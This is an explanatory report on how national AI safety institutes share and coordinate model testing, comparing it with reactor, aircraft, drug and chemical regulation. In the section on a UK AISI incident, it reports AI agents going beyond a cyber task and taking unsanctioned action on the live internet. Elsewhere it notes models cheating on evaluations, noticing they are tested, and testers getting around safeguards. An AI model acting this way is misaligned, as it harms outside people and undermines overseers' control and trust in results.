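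Two AI judges also assessed the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. When an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, human annotators counted this as a failure, but some judges let it pass because the agent hadn't finished. In another case, a judge did not classify a request to move money out of stolen accounts as malicious.

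These error rates are a problem for cooperation. Institutes use AI judges because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. If the judge's error rate differs between languages, two institutes that use the same judge in different languages can get different scores for a model that is equally safe in both.

### Files with the wrong name

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests on two other open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They used two benchmarks, Intercode, which has 79 puzzles, and Cybench, which has 40 harder ones. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. The institutes first agreed on a common set-up, then each varied different settings.

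The choice of benchmark made by far the largest difference to success rates. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Agents that lost a tool usually worked around the loss, for example by running the missing commands through another tool.

The results also depended partly on chance. When attempting the same Intercode puzzle several times, Model E had both successes and failures on about half of the puzzles, and Model F on 57%. Testing with a single attempt per puzzle could therefore give quite different results from testing with ten. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

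Seah and colleagues raised the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. Model E then tried a much wider variety of commands, but its average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F hardly changed. The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both swap the two models' results. The detailed analysis is more trustworthy here because it includes the measurements.

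The institutes also doubled the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, but this led to almost no extra successes. Model E often used up its allowance by repeating itself, while Model F tended to stop early. Both models date from early to mid-2025 at the latest. A stronger agent may well make better use of a higher limit, and the institutes warned that a low limit could hide what such an agent can do.

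Some failures came mostly from problems in the test environment rather than from the models. In one Intercode puzzle, the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agent couldn't download a file it needed, although a person could open it in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The true effect on the scores is probably smaller, since a better agent could have solved these puzzles another way.

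A common benchmark makes results easier to compare, but any error in it affects every institute's results. If ten institutes ran the puzzle with the misnamed file and got similarly low scores, their agreement would not be good evidence that the model was weak. The institutes found the mistake by reading transcripts, which takes much longer than comparing scores.

### How much work the exercises saved

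Members divided the work sensibly. In the third exercise, Canada assessed the Farsi results, France the French ones and Kenya the Kiswahili ones, and the other institutes could use their findings. Members also split up the analysis of the cybersecurity transcripts. No one has published an estimate of the hours this saved.

The institutes were comparing testing methods in these exercises, which did not replace any country's review of a model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes explicitly warned against treating the second exercise's results as evidence that a system was unsafe or ready for release. Because the institutes chose models that were already public, they mostly avoided the access and confidentiality problems involved in testing a developer's unreleased model.

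Outsiders can't fully repeat the third exercise either, because its report doesn't name any of the models. The pilot was more open, naming the model and giving each institute's score. To check a partner's work, an institute needs at least the model's name and version, the settings and the transcripts. Participants in the exercises had these, but readers of the published reports may not.

### Did the United States withdraw?

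Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that the Network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments". The list of participants partly supports this. The US helped lead the pilot and contributed advice and analysis to the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, but it is not listed as a participant in the third.

However, "withdrew" suggests a clear break, and Rost doesn't say when or how it happened. The third exercise used an American version of Cybench, with code from CAISI. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), an American representative attended the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver where members presented the results. In December, CAISI hosted the next meeting, in San Diego, and in February 2026 NIST promised to keep advocating for American interests in the Network's discussions. CAISI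 and UK AISI have also written a joint paper on how to analyse evaluation logs.

The US appears to have stopped taking a visible part in the joint tests but continued to work on common methods. The change still matters for coordinating evaluations because several leading developers are American. A network can write good guidance with American help, but it loses a lot of experience if the American institute doesn't test alongside the others.

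### Eight points of agreement

AISI's account of the San Diego meeting lists eight areas of consensus and several open questions.

Most of the consensus is fairly general. Members agreed that evaluators should know why they are running a test, check its quality, report each evaluation separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. Evaluators should also describe their methods in enough detail that others can, in principle, repeat the tests. Members further agreed that results should include uncertainty estimates and apply outside the test, that the set-up should suit the purpose, and that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

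The earlier exercises had shown why some of these points needed stating, though few evaluators would object to any of them. The agreement on languages, for example, came after members had seen safeguards weaken in translation. NIST called the consensus "preliminary", and, like the reactor regulators' common positions, it is not binding.

Members had not settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model, which is a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. For instance, someone testing whether a model can write malicious code might also have to explain how a criminal would use the code and what would stop them. Members were also unsure what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, how much they should publish, and how far to standardize report templates.

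The last question was how to test a complete AI system. A bank's chatbot, for example, consists of a model plus instructions, filters and access to customer data, and the system can be unsafe even if the model is safe. In a paper that AISI summarized in July 2026, Singapore's institute recommended testing systems in realistic environments, measuring how they reach a result as well as the result itself, and combining fixed rules, AI judges and human reviewers.

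France's institute wrote about priorities, advising evaluators to ask first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. It also advised them to start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. This is good advice for an institute with a small budget, but a light test can miss an ability that appears only after careful elicitation. Canada's paper dealt with what to publish.

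### The guidance of July 2026

*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turned part of the consensus into more practical advice. It covers automated evaluations, in which an evaluator runs an existing benchmark and a program or an AI judge grades the responses.

Its most useful distinction is between producing a response and scoring it. Scoring should be the same for all the models in a comparison, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This distinction shows how to handle both disagreements from the pilot. Singapore's parsing problem affected scoring, so the institutes were right to remove it. The reading scores differed because of prompting, so whether to make the prompts identical depends on the purpose of the test.

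The guidance also explains how to avoid misleading results during elicitation. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for first experiments, typically 70–80% for improving the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

Using only some of the tasks for the final score makes that score less precise, especially on small benchmarks. If an evaluator keeps 25 of 100 tasks for the final score and the model solves 40% of them, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, twice what it would be with all 100. Two institutes could then easily differ by 15 points by chance. The guidance describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks matters more, but many difficult benchmarks are small. Cybench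 has 40 puzzles, which would leave about ten for the final score.

Other advice is for evaluators to keep complete logs and note the model version, the company running it, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. The same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it, sometimes because of a faulty configuration. Evaluators should also check AI judges against human verdicts on a representative sample. They should watch for models that cheat, for example by looking up the answers online, and for signs that a model has noticed it is being tested.

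The guidance is closer to the chemicals regulators' record-keeping rules than to their test guidelines, because it leaves most settings to the evaluator, who has to justify and record them. Two institutes could follow all the advice and still report 73.3 and 82.7 for the same model, but they would be able to see why. Nobody checks whether evaluators follow the guidance, and no institute has to accept a result because the evaluator followed it.

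### What the guidance leaves out

The document explicitly excludes how to build new evaluations and how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and tests that need experts to judge professional skills. It doesn't cover propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) or human uplift (how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search).

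Members started with automated evaluations because new evaluators will probably run these first. This was reasonable, and agreeing on guidance for agents would have taken longer. But the guidance excludes safeguards and agents, the main subjects of the second and third of the Network's three exercises. Much of its advice on logs and settings also applies to agents, but members refer evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to agents, such as designing a safe test environment.

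The subjects missing from the guidance also matter for decisions about frontier models. If a model answers 80% of the questions on a biology benchmark, a government would still want to know whether the model helps a beginner do dangerous laboratory work, whether its safeguards prevent this, and how easily someone could get around them. Evaluators can follow the guidance perfectly without answering any of these questions.

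Leaving out interpretation makes agreement easier because each government keeps its own judgement, as it does for chemicals. But some interpretation is technical. For example, evaluators have to decide whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or they didn't elicit it well enough. Common advice on this question would be useful even to governments that disagree about acceptable risk.

After the Network's July meeting in Seoul, AISI announced that members would work on further best practices, particularly for agents. By early December 2026, the Network did not appear to have published a second guidance document or a fourth joint exercise.

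## Unreleased AI models: who may test them, and in what order

The institutes mostly tested open models in their joint exercises, so they did not need permission. An unreleased model usually exists only on its developer's computers, so an outside body can test it only if the developer agrees or is legally required to give access.

Testing a model before release leaves time to act on the results. If a tester finds that a model can break into hospital computers, the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards, and hospitals can fix their software before criminals get access to the model. In 2026 the US government began to influence which other governments could test American models before release, and when.

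### What each institute can demand

The British and American institutes rely on developers to share their models voluntarily. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, AI companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, and Britain's AI Safety Institute soon began doing so. But the agreement was only a political promise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and would need legislation to get it. CAISI, the American institute, works under voluntary memoranda with individual companies.

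The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the power to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk to the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the office has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

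However, these duties concern models on the EU market. The office therefore has less power over a model before its release, and it probably has none over a model that a company offers only to American customers.

Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the law sets no penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks and to report to the science ministry. It doesn't require the Korean institute to test a system before release. Singapore's institute is part of a university and tests models by agreement.

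| Institute | Usual access to an unreleased model | Can it insist? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Developer's consent | No |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements with developers | No |
| EU AI Office | Developer's consent | Yes, once the model is on the EU market |
| Japan | Developer's consent | No |
| South Korea | Developer's consent | No, but the largest developers must report on risks to the ministry |
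| Singapore | Developer's consent | No |

If UK AISI finds a serious problem, the developer can legally release the model anyway.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024 and jointly tested two unreleased models late that year: an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute lists both tests as joint pre-deployment evaluations.

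The institutes studied the same subjects, including biology, cybersecurity and software development, but ran separate tests meant to complement each other. They published a joint report on each model. Running different tests gave them broader coverage and let them compare findings, but it probably saved little work, and the developer had to arrange access for both institutes.

Claude far outperformed other models on biological research, engineering and reasoning tasks, according to the business magazine Raconteur. Its safeguards were less robust, and the testers found several ways around them. The British institute had evaluated 22 models when Raconteur profiled it, but had published only two detailed evaluations. A government outside the partnership had little to rely on for the others unless the institute shared its findings privately.

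Around the time of the joint tests, the AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe. It planned to test in three tiers. Light, automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they revealed a worrying jump in ability, the evaluators would spend another one to two weeks on deeper elicitation and having some experts try to misuse the model. The most thorough tests, which could include experiments with human participants, would take several weeks.

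The institute did not know how well a light test could replace a deep one, so a partner that wants to rely on a British result needs to know whether it came from a light or a deep test.

### New agreements and a directive

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research.

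This was a sharp change for an administration that had abolished earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities. The administration was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models. It was unclear what standards CAISI would use.

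On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling several agencies to set up a voluntary testing programme. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory it should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

The government used much stronger means against Anthropic. The company revoked access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive that Axios calls rare. Bloomberg later described what was apparently the same measure as blocking Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The Commerce Department administers many of America's export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology whether or not anyone has found it unsafe.

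Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, it was the first time the US government had preemptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

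Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but the company went along with it. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

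OpenAI had no formal duty to comply, but a request is harder to refuse when the government has just used a directive against a competitor. American testing is therefore voluntary in law but less so in practice.

### A framework nobody else could read

The White House completed the voluntary testing framework by its deadline in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that measure what a model could do in an attack. The government invites companies to take part but can't compel them.

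On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Companies in the programme may have seen it, but a foreign institute can't align its tests with methods it hasn't read. It also can't tell what an American result means without knowing how hard the tests were and how much elicitation the testers did. The government could publish this information and the scoring rules while keeping the individual test questions secret.

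The framework also covers only hacking, at least as Stanciuc describes it. A government worried about biological weapons would need other evidence.

### A tester out of action

While the Americans were finishing their framework, UK AISI had to stop some of its work. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, AI agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovery.

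The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The institute ran it 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent went beyond the task in this way. The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, because a criminal might have the same tools. A more restricted test would have been safer but might have underestimated the models.

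The AI Security Institute published its report on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity that week. It had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, which the institute described as a first phase.

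The pause lasted about two months. New models kept arriving, so any government that had planned to rely on British results for the most dangerous cyber abilities would have had to wait or find another tester. The institute deserves credit for disclosing the incident, since partners can allow for a gap only if they know about it. Agents had also taken unintended actions during evaluations elsewhere in the sector. If several institutes use similar environments, one flaw could force them all to pause at the same time.

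### American review first

Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organizations. Stan reports that Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give other partners, including foreign ones, access as quickly as possible.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

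The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The White House wanted American systems to be secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

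There is a reasonable argument for this order. If a model can find hundreds of flaws in government software, officials will want to fix as many as possible before more people can use the model. Each additional tester is also another place the model, or a list of the flaws it has found, could leak from.

But the UK uses much of the same software. A flaw that the model finds in a common make of router puts British hospitals at risk as well as American ones, and a later start gives the British less time to fix it. Keeping the model from one allied institute also does little to improve the developers' own security. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

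The order of testing matters most when time is short. Suppose a developer finishes a model four weeks before launch. If the British and American institutes start together, each has four weeks, probably enough for the first two British tiers. If the British institute has to wait three weeks for the American review, it has one week left, barely enough for a light test and a report. The developer could postpone the launch, but it has competitors and no duty to wait for the British institute.

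Testing one after the other could save work if the Americans shared their results, because the British could then concentrate on what CAISI had left out. But the reported request was only to delay access. It also put CAISI, the much smaller institute, first. Other American agencies can help CAISI, but if the American review takes longer than planned, every partner has to wait.

UK AISI could still test models after release if the developer offered them in Britain, and it could study open models. In work summarized on its website, the institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models are therefore useful for seeing what criminals will soon be able to run themselves, but they are a poor guide to what a closed model about to be released can do.

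UK AISI's pause in its highest-risk cyber evaluations overlapped with the dispute and was still in effect when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their models on 22 September. Even with early access, it couldn't have run the tests most relevant to the American concern. It therefore probably lost less from the request in cybersecurity than in subjects such as biology, where it had announced no pause.

### The reversal in October

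Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, led the British government's private lobbying. The government had few ways to apply pressure. Canada could withhold certificates from American jets until it was satisfied with them, but the UK has no such approval process for AI models.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models without going against the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Butcher adds that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters, so the Telegraph was at first the only source for the news.

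Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. It must have been longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had already held that model back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will have privileged access. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British testing companies and researching how to verify what developers and agents do.

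By early December, UK AISI was again testing some of the most advanced American models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the institute's hardest simulated network. This fits the reversal, although the institute could also have run the test after the models were released.

The two governments still disagreed about regulation. On 29 September, during the dispute, Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. On 9 October, however, Trump's new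 AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Narayan planned to take a different position in a speech on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story. According to Butcher, he was going to warn that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Those rules were for companies that run critical infrastructure and would not give UK AISI a right to see anyone's model. The next day, the Cabinet Office announced the renewed partnership with Canada, including a plan to explore staff exchanges.

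### Independent checks inside the companies

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four principles, one of which is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks properly. He told a parliamentary committee that these experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

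An embedded expert could see a model months before launch, while the company was still training it or had begun to use it internally. Such early access is becoming more important. In a letter that Burnham read out, UK AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to control them. Testing in the last weeks before release would be too late for a problem that arises inside the company.

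Even with access, the expert might not be free to share the findings with anyone else. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning Burnham, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good security reasons for such redactions, but a foreign institute can rely only on what it is allowed to read.

Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and the UK will pursue an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. The offer could spare smaller countries the cost of building their own testing teams. But if they rely on British evaluations of unreleased American models, their access will also depend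 on the US government.

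## What the schemes have in common and where they differ

What one country takes over from another ranges from a test method to a finished certificate.

| Case | What countries share or recognize | Legal basis | Information rules | Duplicated work removed | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactors (MDEP) | Findings, common positions | Terms of reference, no treaty | Restricted library; terms differ between members | No estimate | Multinational approval, dropped by 2007 |
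| Small reactors | Joint reviews and reports | Voluntary; memoranda between regulators | Company must agree to give all regulators the same documents | "Months" of effort on one fuel review | Redesigns and cancelled projects |
| Aircraft (US–EU) | Certificates | Binding agreement | Agreed procedures for trade secrets | All review of minor changes, part of the review of new types | New types, especially since the 737 MAX |
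| Drug factories (US–EU) | Inspections | Binding agreement and US statute | Full reports, under confidentiality commitments | About one FDA inspection in six (2023) | Vaccines and plasma products |
| Cancer drugs (Orbis) | Assessments in progress | Confidentiality agreements | Regulators read one another's reviews | No estimate | Each country still decides alone |
| Chemicals | Test data | Binding OECD decision | Company sends its study to each regulator | About 309 million euros a year | Tests without an OECD guideline |
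| IT security | Certificates, up to a limit | Arrangement between governments | Public summary; laboratory's report stays private | Unknown | Deeper evaluations |
| Network's joint tests | Methods and results, mostly on open models | None; voluntary | Participants exchange logs and transcripts | None; they replaced no review | Interpreting results |
| Unreleased AI models | Some findings, mainly US–UK | Memoranda, developer's consent | Developer decides, under US government influence | Probably little | US request of September 2026 |

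Nine cases are too few to isolate a cause, and only two have useful figures on savings. The cases can still be evidence against an explanation that seems obvious.

### Sharing results but not judgements

Regulators seem to find it easier to share measurements than opinions about acceptable risk. Chemicals regulators have to accept a rat study done in another country, but they may still ban the substance. Their scheme has the largest documented saving. The US and the EU recognize each other's inspections of drug factories but not each other's approvals of drugs.

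Aircraft certification is the main counterexample to this explanation. When the FAA approves a minor change to a jet, EASA accepts the conclusion without looking at the evidence. Countries that recognize each other's IT security certificates are also accepting conclusions. Reactor regulators, by contrast, had trouble sharing even calculations.

*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) distinguishes between a government setting a requirement and someone then assessing whether a product meets it. If two countries have the same precise requirement, the assessment is close to a measurement, and the second country can accept the first country's conclusion fairly safely. This is why the rules for shipping radioactive material became easier to apply across borders once they named specific tests instead of a "maximum credible accident".

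If the requirements differ, a laboratory has to learn the foreign rules and assess the product separately for each market, which saves the company little. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that the European Commission concluded in 2004, mainly from its 1998 agreement with the United States, that recognizing certificates without aligning the underlying standards had proved unattainable. Countries can therefore share judgements only after they have settled most of them by writing similar rules.

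### Checking the other side's competence

The 1998 agreement on drug factories failed while the FDA still doubted some European inspectors. Its replacement worked after the FDA assessed the inspectorates of 28 countries. The chemicals and IT security schemes also send teams to check their members.

Members of the IT security arrangement have checked one another for years but still don't have to recognize most deep evaluations. Foreign authorities had long experience of the FAA's work when they accepted its approval of the 737 MAX. An audit can show that an authority usually does good work, but not that it did so on a particular aircraft.

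Who wants the check to succeed also matters. In 1998 American trade officials pushed for the agreement, while the FDA and OSHA, the workplace safety agency, were reluctant. Nicolaidis and Shaffer write that the two agencies obstructed it where they thought it might compromise their missions. The Europeans also had doubts, because the United States had no coordinated system for accrediting its laboratories. NIST, which now houses CAISI, set up a programme to vouch for them. The 2017 agreement had better prospects because the FDA itself wanted to free inspectors for work in Asia.

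### Permission to exchange secrets

The FDA could not send complete inspection reports to Europe until it had made new confidentiality commitments. Reactor regulators without common terms only partly reached their goal of sharing information. Both cases suggest that cooperation depends on the legal power to share confidential information.

In the chemicals scheme, regulators do not need to share studies with one another, because each company sends its own study wherever it wants to sell. In IT security, governments recognize certificates without seeing the laboratory's full report. Participants in the Network's joint tests could show one another nearly everything and still removed no duplicated review, which also counts against the idea that limits on sharing information explain the duplication.

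Sharing confidential information matters most for joint review and reliance, where the second regulator has to follow the first one's reasoning. Recognition requires less exchange in each case because the second country has agreed not to repeat the work, but that country is also less able to notice a mistake.

### Few members or similar ones

The American and Canadian reactor regulators worked as one technical staff, whereas the Nuward review slowed when it grew from three members to six. Even the Network depends on a small core. Singapore, Japan and the UK led both later joint exercises, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

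A large group can apply a finished rule because most members only have to accept the results they are sent. The chemicals scheme, with 38 OECD countries and seven others, is the clearest example, and the IT security arrangement has 36 participants. A joint review is harder for a large group because every member has to supply experts at the same time. Small groups can also fail, as Britain and France did when they did not meet often enough to maintain their agreement on transport packages.

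Similarity is harder to test. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call compatibility a "stretchable concept", which can explain an agreement only if one measures it independently of whether the countries agreed. Otherwise any two countries that agree will look similar. They found rich countries reluctant to recognize poorer countries' assessments, but the chemicals scheme admitted India, Malaysia and Thailand once their inspectors had passed the same evaluation as everyone else's. The United States and Canada have similar aviation rules but still quarrelled over business jets.

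None of the four explanations covers demand. American firms had little to gain from the electrical safety part of the 1998 agreement because they could already sell their equipment in Europe without an outside laboratory's certificate, and no American group pressed OSHA to put that part into effect. AI developers do have a reason to support cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that they won't want to arrange access differently for each institute or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence.

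### What two reviewers miss together

Developers are right to call a second review wasteful if it can only repeat the first. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of serious flaw 20% of the time. If a second, equally good reviewer fails independently of the first, both miss the flaw 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the second reviewer misses it in exactly the same cases as the first, the rate stays at 20% and the second review achieves nothing.

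Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all reviewers miss the same 10% of these flaws, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer then still misses 20% overall, and the chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is 10% + 90% × (1/9)², or about 11%.

| Number of reviews | Independent | Partly shared blind spot | Same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
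| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

In the middle column, a third review hardly helps, and a hundred more could not bring the figure below 10%. Adding one reviewer who works differently enough to catch what the others all miss would help more than those hundred reviews.

The overlap can determine whether a second review is worth its cost. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing such a flaw, the flaw would cause $100 million of harm, and a second review costs $500,000. If the reviewers are independent, there is a 16% chance that the first misses the flaw and the second catches it (20% minus 4%). The second review's expected benefit is then 5% × 16% × $100 million = $800,000, which exceeds its cost. With the partly shared blind spot, the 16% falls to about 9% and the expected benefit to about $440,000, which is less than the review costs.

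These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the overlap between real regulators, but the cases give some idea of where it is large. The situation of the countries that approved the 737 MAX based on the FAA's review was close to the right-hand column. Repeating the titanium dioxide study in the same strain of rat would probably have been wasteful too, because the study's main weakness was that it didn't answer the question about DNA damage.

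A second review protects people when the reviewer uses a different method, knows about local conditions, or is free of the pressures the first reviewer faced. It also protects them when the first reviewer lacked information, as the FAA did about MCAS, provided the second reviewer asks for that information. Reading the first reviewer's file is unlikely to be enough.

### Shared test suites

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several national institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, and they would like it to become the industry standard. That would make testing cheaper, but a bug in Inspect could then affect several institutes at once.

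Repeating the same test is a good way to find testers' mistakes, and it exposed Singapore's marking error in the Network's pilot exercise. But repetition would never have corrected the puzzle that gave the agent a wrong file name. Running different tests is a better way to find flaws in the tests themselves.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES's July guidance, says that more varied questions within a single benchmark reduce the risk that a quirk they all share will distort the result. The same reasoning applies to a group of institutes.

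Each additional user of a shared suite raises the chance that its questions will leak into a model's training data, so NAAIMES recommends keeping the questions or answers private. Automated tests also favour abilities that a machine can easily score. If every institute relies on such tests, the institutes may all neglect the same dangers, even if each writes its own questions.

### Why recognition needs upkeep

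In Nicolaidis and Shaffer's account, mutual recognition transfers authority from the host country, where people use a product, to the home country it comes from. They argue that governments always attach conditions, and therefore call it "managed" recognition. Governments can adjust four things:

- what the partner has to prove beforehand
- how automatically each product gets in
- how much the recognition covers
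- what checks remain afterwards

Regulators can make recognition narrower or less automatic where they have less confidence. The FDA had limited confidence in Slovakia's inspectorate, so it recognized inspections of only one kind of factory. The aviation authorities automatically accept a new lamp but not new flight control software. A government can also start with narrow recognition and widen it as it gains experience.

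The remaining checks matter because a partner can change. An inspectorate that deserved recognition in 2019 may since have lost its best people or part of its budget. Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish trust, which exists between particular officials, from confidence, which rests on current knowledge of how the other system works. Continued monitoring replaces some of the trust with confidence. *Trust and Mutual Recognition in the Services Directive*, a study of EU law, cites Nicolaidis's blunter terms for this monitoring, "mutual monitoring" and "reciprocal spying", which keep governments from cheating.

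Monitoring takes time, though, and the regulators who most need to save work may be too busy to read what their partners send them.

Agreements generally allow a country to withdraw if monitoring finds a serious problem, but Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this the "nuclear option". By 2002, according to a trade report they cite, the EU was set to leave the electrical safety part of its agreement with the United States. Leaving was fairly easy because that part had never worked. It becomes much harder once companies depend on recognition, as airlines do. EASA responded more practically to the 737 MAX crashes by examining new Boeing designs more closely while staying in the agreement.

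Even a competent home regulator may put its own citizens first. In a 2005 paper on trade, Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe the American system as strongly accountable at home but much less so to people abroad. That description also fits the White House's September 2026 request that developers hold new models back from UK AISI.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The older schemes mostly cover products that stay the same for years. Developers may change an AI model within weeks, and new instructions or tools can change what it does even when the model itself stays the same. IT security has a milder form of this problem, because a certificate covers one version of a product and companies keep patching it. Aviation regulators handle changes better by classifying each one and reviewing only those that might matter. To copy this, AI institutes would have to know which changes matter, but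 a small amount of extra training might affect an ability nobody thought to retest.

The speed at which developers replace models also limits how many countries can review a model in turn. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. If all ten members of the Network took 30 days one after another, the reviews would take ten months, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

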